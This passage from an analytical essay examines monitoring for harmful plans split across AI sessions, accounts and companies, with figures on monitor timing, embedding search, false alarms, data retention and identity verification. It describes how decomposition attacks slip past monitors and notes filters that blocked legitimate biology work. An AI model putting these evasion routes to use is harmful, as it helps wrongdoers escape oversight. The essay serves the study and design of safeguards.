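Almost all the badly timed flags on split tasks came too early. Late flags made up at most 3 per cent of harmful records for any set-up in the table. Of the 21 early flags that Pramod and colleagues examined closely, 18 were on preparation, such as drafting a phishing message or looking for someone's login details. Two were on steps that were already harmful, so the window should probably have opened sooner, and one had no basis.

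Monitors get no credit for flags raised before the agent's first harmful commitment, but many people would want to know that an agent was drafting a phishing email, whether or not it had committed to sending it. If the window for credit opens four messages sooner, the best monitor's score rises from 50 to 63 per cent. The monitor that rated the purpose of all the requests often flagged the user's message just before the commitment, which was one message too early to count. Counting only its scores on the agent's own messages raised its timing figure from 17 to 41 per cent.

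An early flag is useful if the company sends the record to a human reviewer, who then has time to think while the plan is still being prepared. If the company instead stops the agent automatically at every such flag, it will also block a security trainer who wants a sample phishing email for a staff course.

Monitors also flagged records in which the agent had done no harm because it refused to take what would have been its first harmful action. With most of the models tested, monitors that rated the agent's actions flagged between 28 and 48 per cent of these records. The monitor that rated the purpose of the requests flagged at least 82 per cent wherever it had a usable threshold. It gave high scores even to the refusals themselves, apparently because they mentioned the harmful request.

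Real plans may be harder to catch. A single model wrote all the agents' messages for the split tasks and made up their tools' results. It knew the harmful goal as it wrote, and sometimes acted on it sooner than the requests required. Pramod and colleagues also warn that good results here don't show how well the monitor would work against an attacker who deliberately tries to avoid it. They did insert unrelated harmless requests into some plans, but this lowered the share flagged by the Gemma monitor by only one to five percentage points.

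The windows are also uncertain. Claude Opus 5 decided where each one opened on the split tasks, and a model from another company that judged 40 of the same records chose exactly the same message in 27. In 105 of the 1,164 harmful records, Claude found no concretely harmful action before or at the goal, so these records have no window and are not in the timing figures. Yet a plan with no plainly harmful step is splitting in the strict sense, and most needs testing.

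Finally, a false-positive limit of 10 per cent is generous. When the researchers lowered it to 2 per cent, five of the six combinations of monitor and attack they checked with Gemma could meet the limit only by flagging nothing.

### Finding pieces in separate sessions

Each plan the Oxford monitors checked was contained in a single conversation. If a user starts a new session for every question, the company must first find the pieces of the plan among its other records.

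The obvious method, searching for earlier requests that resemble the new one, can miss steps of the same plan because they needn't have similar meanings. Such searches often use an *embedding model*, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* gives the example of someone who wants to sell fake concert tickets. They might ask about the security features of tickets, printing images at home, photographs for online listings, and resale websites. A search based on the first question would return other questions about ticket security, many of them from people with a different purpose, and could miss the one about printing.

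Liao and colleagues therefore trained an embedding model to place requests close together if they serve the same goal. They started with MiniLM, a very small model with 22 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that training changes. At each step of training, the model received two pieces from each of 256 goals. Its error for one goal was

−ln(*a* / (*a* + *b*)),

where *a* grows with the similarity of the two pieces that share the goal and *b* is the total for pairs that mix one of those pieces with a piece of another goal. If *a* is 2 and *b* is 8, the error is 1.61. If training brings the matching pieces closer and moves the others away, so that *a* is 8 and *b* is 2, the error falls to 0.22. The model can reduce its error only by learning which different-looking requests belong together.

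The training data came from about 2,100 harmful and harmless goals, and included reworded versions of many pieces. The researchers tested the model on 2,005 pieces, also reworded, from 334 new goals. For each piece, they measured what share of the other pieces of the same goal appeared in the first ten search results. The trained model found 65 per cent, compared with 53 per cent for MiniLM without the extra training and 59 per cent for the best of three much larger embedding models.

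A second model then read the new request alongside those the search had found and judged whether they formed part of a harmful task. The results below are for five retrieved requests at a time.

| Judging model | Harmful pieces flagged, of 1,102 | Harmless pieces flagged, of 903 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 793 (72%) | 130 (14%) |
| Qwen3-8B | 817 (74%) | 78 (9%) |
| Qwen3-14B | 645 (59%) | 32 (4%) |
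| Llama-3.1-8B | 843 (76%) | 81 (9%) |

The largest judge was the most cautious about calling anything harmful, so it raised the fewest false alarms and missed the most misuse.

These figures describe a late stage of the plan. A goal had six pieces on average, and when the researchers tested each piece, all the others were already in the records. At the start of a real plan, there are no earlier pieces to find. A comparison in the same study gives a rough idea of how detection might improve as the pieces arrive. The researchers replaced the search results with other pieces chosen at random from the same goal. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 47 per cent of the harmful requests when given one other piece, 65 per cent with three and 78 per cent with five. By the time the judge can read six pieces together, a typical attacker is asking the last question and already has the answers to the rest. The company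 can still refuse to answer the last question, but that helps only if the plan can't go ahead without the answer.

The figure in the last row of the table is also very close to the 78 per cent that the same judge reached when given pieces known to belong to the same goal. Better searching would therefore add little at that stage. Even with several genuine pieces, the judge missed more than a fifth of the harmful requests.

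The pieces were fairly easy to find among ordinary chatbot requests, but much harder to find among requests that resembled them. When Liao and colleagues mixed the pieces with 50,000 requests from real chatbot users, the top search result still belonged to the right goal for about 96 per cent of the pieces. When they added five similar requests with a different goal for each piece, the figure fell to 77 per cent.

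Harmful pieces were harder to match than harmless ones. With the look-alikes and some further competing goals added, the five embedding models ranked a piece of the right goal first for 88 to 96 per cent of harmless requests, but for only 51 to 62 per cent of harmful ones. This is a weakness in a defence, because the harmful pieces are the ones it needs to connect. For example, a company using such a search might reliably connect the questions of someone planning a garden but confuse a forger's questions with a collector's.

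### Separate accounts, companies and computers

All of this assumes that the company knows which requests belong together. The list of suspicious prompts needs one stable account for each user. So does *Magnet* (2026), which tracks the capability a user builds up over separate sessions. *Magnet* assumes that attackers don't spread their activity over several accounts, and it leaves other ways of linking users, such as internet addresses, to future work.

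Brown and colleagues point out that an attacker who changes accounts may need new payment details or proof of identity each time, and that a company may notice unusual patterns of new accounts. They suggest that AI companies could borrow identity checks from banking. The activist who used other customers' access keys showed that stolen accounts would get around such checks.

A company could also look for plans across all its accounts. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) addresses an attacker who opens many new accounts with one company and gives each a harmless-looking part of a hacking task. Splitting a plan across accounts therefore doesn't always hide it. But Sun and colleagues' proof still applies. If four strangers ask about ticket security, home printing, listing photographs and resale websites, the company can't tell from its records whether anyone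 is combining the answers, and with millions of users some questions will fit together by chance.

Searching one company's records will not find questions the user asked another company. Banks report their suspicions to one place, FinCEN, but the monitors described here have no shared set of reports to consult.

Pramod and colleagues note that when one agent hands out work to others, the natural place to watch is the record of the agent in charge, since it contains every request. If that agent is a downloaded model on the wrongdoer's own computer, no company has the record. A strong enough downloaded model may not even need help from another model. In Brown and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-235B answered 73 per cent of the biology questions correctly both alone and with GPT-5's help. The way the questions were selected favoured it somewhat, because a Qwen3 model was among those that had to agree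 on each answer. Still, Qwen3-235B would have scored the same alone even if a monitor at OpenAI had caught every piece sent to GPT-5.

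## What does cumulative judgement cost innocent people?

Monitors also flag innocent people, who vastly outnumber wrongdoers, so even a small error rate produces mostly false alarms. Suppose 100 of an AI service's million users are wrongdoers, and a monitor flags 90 per cent of them and 1 per cent of everyone else. It flags 90 wrongdoers and 9,999 innocent people, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged users has done anything wrong.

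The problem is easy to miss in research because benchmarks contain so many harmful cases. The main set of split tasks that Pramod and colleagues built has 582 harmful records and 583 harmless ones. If a monitor caught 90 per cent of the harmful records at their false-positive limit of 10 per cent, roughly nine in ten of its alarms would be correct. Among the million users, the same monitor would raise 90 true alarms and 99,990 false ones, so only about one alarm in 1,100 would be correct. Pramod and colleagues point out that misuse is rare outside benchmarks, and they treat the limit as the fixed rate of false alarms a company will accept, but few companies could handle false alarms on nearly 100,000 people.

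To make at least half of its alarms true, the company would have to flag no more than one innocent user in 11,000 and still catch the 90 wrongdoers. A second, more expensive check is a more realistic way to improve the odds. Suppose it confirms 90 per cent of the true alarms and 1 per cent of the false ones:

| First monitor wrongly flags | False alarms, first check | True alarms, both checks | False alarms, both checks | Share true after both |
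|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of innocent users | 9,999 | 81 | 100 | 45% |
| 10% of innocent users | 99,990 | 81 | 1,000 | 7% |

The second check lets nine more wrongdoers go. If a person spends ten minutes on each case, the check also takes about 1,700 hours for the first row, roughly one employee's working year, and ten times as long for the second.

These figures assume that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reasonably points out that a person who looks at a flag can confirm real misuse and clear false positives. But a reviewer who reads only the record the monitor read may be no better at telling a security tester from an intruder. The reviewer would need other evidence, such as the tester's contract.

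The harm a false alarm does depends on how the company responds. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 passes some blocked questions to a weaker model, which is a nuisance. Under the rules OpenAI introduced with GPT-5, an organisation that repeatedly triggers high-risk flags gets a warning. If the requests continue, usually for seven days, the whole organisation loses access to the model. In the most serious cases, OpenAI investigates the conversation and notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk to others.

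### Whose histories look like plans

An average error rate can hide a much higher rate for a small group. Suppose 10,000 of the million users work in security or biology, and the monitor wrongly flags half of them but only 0.5 per cent of everyone else. Its overall false-positive rate is still about 1 per cent, but it is a hundred times as likely to wrongly flag a specialist as another user. It will also tend to flag the same specialists again the next month, because their work hasn't changed.

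Safety filters have already blocked biologists' legitimate work. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company chose to launch Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because legitimate and harmful biology share so many steps. Makers of live vaccines grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and the scientists behind captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, isolated toxic components of snake venom. In August 2026, a revised filter cut the number of diverted biology questions by about 85 per cent in Anthropic's tests. Patients and students gained most. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, so professional researchers still couldn't use the model for much of their work. OpenAI also acknowledges "high friction for some researchers" in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*. If a monitor added up such flags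 over several months, a virologist would accumulate them just by doing routine work.

Journalists and novelists ask about crimes they don't intend to commit. In January 2025, a man set off a bomb in a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel. The attack left one person dead and seven injured. Brown and colleagues report that he had asked ChatGPT, among other things, about the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. A thriller writer could easily ask the same questions, and a reporter covering the bombing might have had to.

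If a company keeps its monitor's threshold fixed, the harmless customers who send the most messages are the most likely to be flagged, because one mistake can be enough. A monitor with a 0.1 per cent chance of wrongly flagging any one message, and whose mistakes are independent, will flag 1 per cent of harmless users who send 10 messages, about 10 per cent of those who send 100, and 63 per cent of those who send 1,000.

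The list of suspicious prompts that Brown and colleagues tested has a similar bias. Someone who asks ten questions a day asks 3,650 a year. If a guard model flags 1 per cent of them as suspicious, that is about 36, enough to fill all 30 places on the list. The list leaves out the thousands of ordinary questions that would put those prompts in context. The model that reads the list may detect that the entries are unrelated, but a toxicologist's or crime writer's entries will have a great deal in common.

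### Records and promises to customers

To judge a customer's requests together, a company has to keep records of them. By default, OpenAI keeps logs of what business customers send and receive through its API for up to 30 days. Approved customers can instead have *zero data retention*, under which the company keeps no prompts or answers after handling a request. Anthropic offered similar terms, but in June 2026 it began requiring 30 days' retention for its most capable models. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the reason: "Some attacks only become visible across multiple requests." Anthropic's staff can't read the conversations by default, but a small group of approved reviewers can open flagged ones, and a log records each time they do.

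Thirty days of records are enough to catch a plan carried out quickly, but not one spread over months. If someone asks six questions twelve days apart, the company will have deleted the first three by the time the last one arrives, unless it flagged them. Keeping records for a year would close that gap, but it would also expose far more honest conversations to theft or court orders.

Banks, hospitals and law firms often have legal duties about who may see their data, and many found even 30 days of retention difficult. After talking to more than 100 customers, Anthropic designed a system that lets them keep the records in cloud storage they control. Automated monitors search a rolling window of activity for signs of serious misuse and send any flags to the customer's own staff. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable without retention. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention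 for frontier models* (2026) describes a system called Private Safety Processing, which also looks for patterns across requests. In that system, OpenAI receives the type and severity of the suspected misuse, but not the content.

Both designs allow histories to be judged without strangers at an AI company reading them. Sending the flag to the customer makes sense if a thief has stolen an employee's password or an agent is misbehaving, but it makes little sense if the customer is the wrongdoer. OpenAI's signal lets the company act against such a customer, but doesn't let its staff see whether the alarm was false. An innocent customer who appeals may therefore have to hand over the material the system was built to protect. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by OpenAI engineer Tetali, lists appeals among the challenges of this kind of design.

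These arrangements are for businesses. Anthropic already kept the conversations of people on consumer plans, so a novelist with a personal subscription has less privacy than a bank.

Anthropic had earlier tried studying users in aggregate instead of individually. Clio, which it described in a 2024 paper, uses a model to summarise conversations and sort them into groups, so that analysts can read about the groups without reading the conversations. This works well for discovering that many people are attempting a new kind of fraud. But one person's plan might consist of a single question in each of six large, innocent groups, and nobody will find it without looking at that person's questions together. The 2026 systems do this, so they need a record for each customer.

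Linking accounts can cause another kind of mistake. Suppose two flatmates share an internet connection. One is a nurse who asks about overdoses, and the other writes crime novels and asks how the police establish a time of death. Each history is ordinary, but if the company decides that both accounts belong to one person, the combined history looks like preparation for a murder.

A shared list that barred anyone flagged by even one company would multiply such errors. If three companies each wrongly flag 1 per cent of innocent users, independently of one another, the list would bar about 3 per cent of the innocent people who use all three, triple the share that one company would flag alone. Requiring two flags would cut that to about 0.03 per cent, but a wrongdoer who sends each company only harmless pieces may not get any flags. To join those pieces, the companies would have to share the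 questions themselves, including everyone else's, which is hard to reconcile with what they have just promised their customers.

### Checking who is asking

Instead of guessing from someone's questions whether they are a security tester, a company can ask for proof. This could supply the information that a second reading of the same record lacks. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) offers three levels of access:

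- **Defense Access** covers work such as analysing malware and confirming flaws. Individuals can apply with a government photo ID, a description of their work and possibly a live selfie.
- **Red Team Access** covers authorised break-in tests and is for organisations only. They need background checks, strict account security and evidence of expertise, such as a professional accreditation.
- **Specialized Access** covers tests of systems such as power grids. Anthropic reviews each organisation together with the US government.

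OpenAI's equivalent also starts with a government ID check. Since 1 September 2026 it has required individual members to log in with a hardware-backed passkey, as Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports.

OpenAI gives trusted access for biology research to organisations. In *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, it asks for verifiable identity and a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. The institution must also name someone to watch for insider threats, report suspected misuse within 24 hours, and pay certain costs if its access leads to claims by third parties. GPT-Rosalind, a model built for the life sciences, was at first open only to US enterprises. Eligible organisations worldwide have been able to apply since September, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). Anthropic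 also has a verification programme for life scientists.

Verification can be quick for people with an obvious record. AppSec Santa (2026) describes a security researcher whom Claude blocked one morning and Anthropic approved about three hours later. Based on a small early group, the newsletter tentatively suggests that published work and a firm with customers help a lot.

A freelance tester would have a harder time. As an individual, she can get only Defense Access, which doesn't cover break-in tests. If she registers a firm and has none of the listed credentials, the firm must be at least a year old and have two certified testers, so she would need a colleague. These requirements wouldn't apply if the firm had recently been publicly credited with discovering a software flaw. She would then need separate approval to work for clients.

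Better paperwork won't help some honest applicants. Anthropic considers an organisation's legal environment and the risk that someone could compel it to share its access, and is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. SecurityBrief US reports that OpenAI is tightening its limits on high-risk entities and jurisdictions. Novelists also have no profession to verify under any of these schemes.

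Verification would reduce false alarms but not eliminate them. If 8,000 of the 10,000 specialists in the earlier example join a verification programme, and the monitor stops flagging their authorised work, false alarms fall from about 9,950 to 5,950. The 90 true alarms would still be only 1.5 per cent of all alarms, assuming none of the wrongdoers has joined.

Special access does not remove the need to judge histories either. Anthropic requires data retention from everyone in its cyber programme by default, because a passport shows who opened an account but not what they will do with it or who might steal it. A harder problem is that someone who splits a plan well has no reason to apply, since they never make the requests that special access unlocks.

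The programmes could also help against splitting indirectly. If qualified people have another route, a company can more easily justify blocking a whole subject for everyone else, as Anthropic did with professional virology. The block then covers each piece of a plan in that subject, so no one has to work out how the pieces fit together. This is a return to rules on single steps, with an exception for people who can get verified. It protects the privacy of unverified people but denies them answers, and it fails if a plan can draw on subjects that aren't blocked, such as cookery, chemistry homework and postal regulations.

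### A few severe harms, or everyone's conversations

The case for watching accounts is strongest when the harm is enormous and the response is mild. Suppose each of the 90 wrongdoers caught had a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 1,000 people. Stopping them would save 90 lives on average, and most people would accept 9,999 innocent users getting a weaker model for a while in exchange. But closing 9,999 innocent accounts to stop 90 spammers would be out of proportion. Anthropic defends its biology filter on similar grounds, saying that false positives were frustrating but misuse could be catastrophic.

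Would-be mass murderers are also much rarer than spammers. If there is one among the million users, the monitor still raises about 10,000 false alarms and at most one true one. Defenders of monitoring reply that a monitor for one severe harm can be far more selective. A false-positive rate of 0.01 per cent would produce 100 false alarms, few enough for experts to examine each carefully. That is a sensible aim, but a selective monitor relies on strong signs of a particular harm, and a well-split plan has had those signs removed. Nobody has shown that a monitor can be that selective and still detect the pieces.

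People who see this as general surveillance object to the software reading the other 999,900 records. To find one plan, it has to read everyone's questions about their illnesses, debts and marriages, and some people will stop asking. These critics also doubt that the list of harms will stay short. Once the records and the software exist, adding another category takes little work, and authorities ended up using the structuring law, which was meant to catch organised criminals, to take money from shopkeepers. OpenAI's criteria for going to the police are deliberately flexible, because a user "may not explicitly discuss the target, means, and timing" of planned violence. That flexibility is essential to anyone worried about plans split into pieces, but it is also the kind of discretion that critics of surveillance least want a company to have.

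I think the critics are right about that last point, even if the monitoring is justified. Congress eventually gave people the right to prompt notice and the chance of a hearing after the tax authority seized their cash. Anthropic lets rejected applicants to its cyber programme try again after seven days, but reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. People whose work only resembles a violation need a way to appeal to someone outside the company that judged them.
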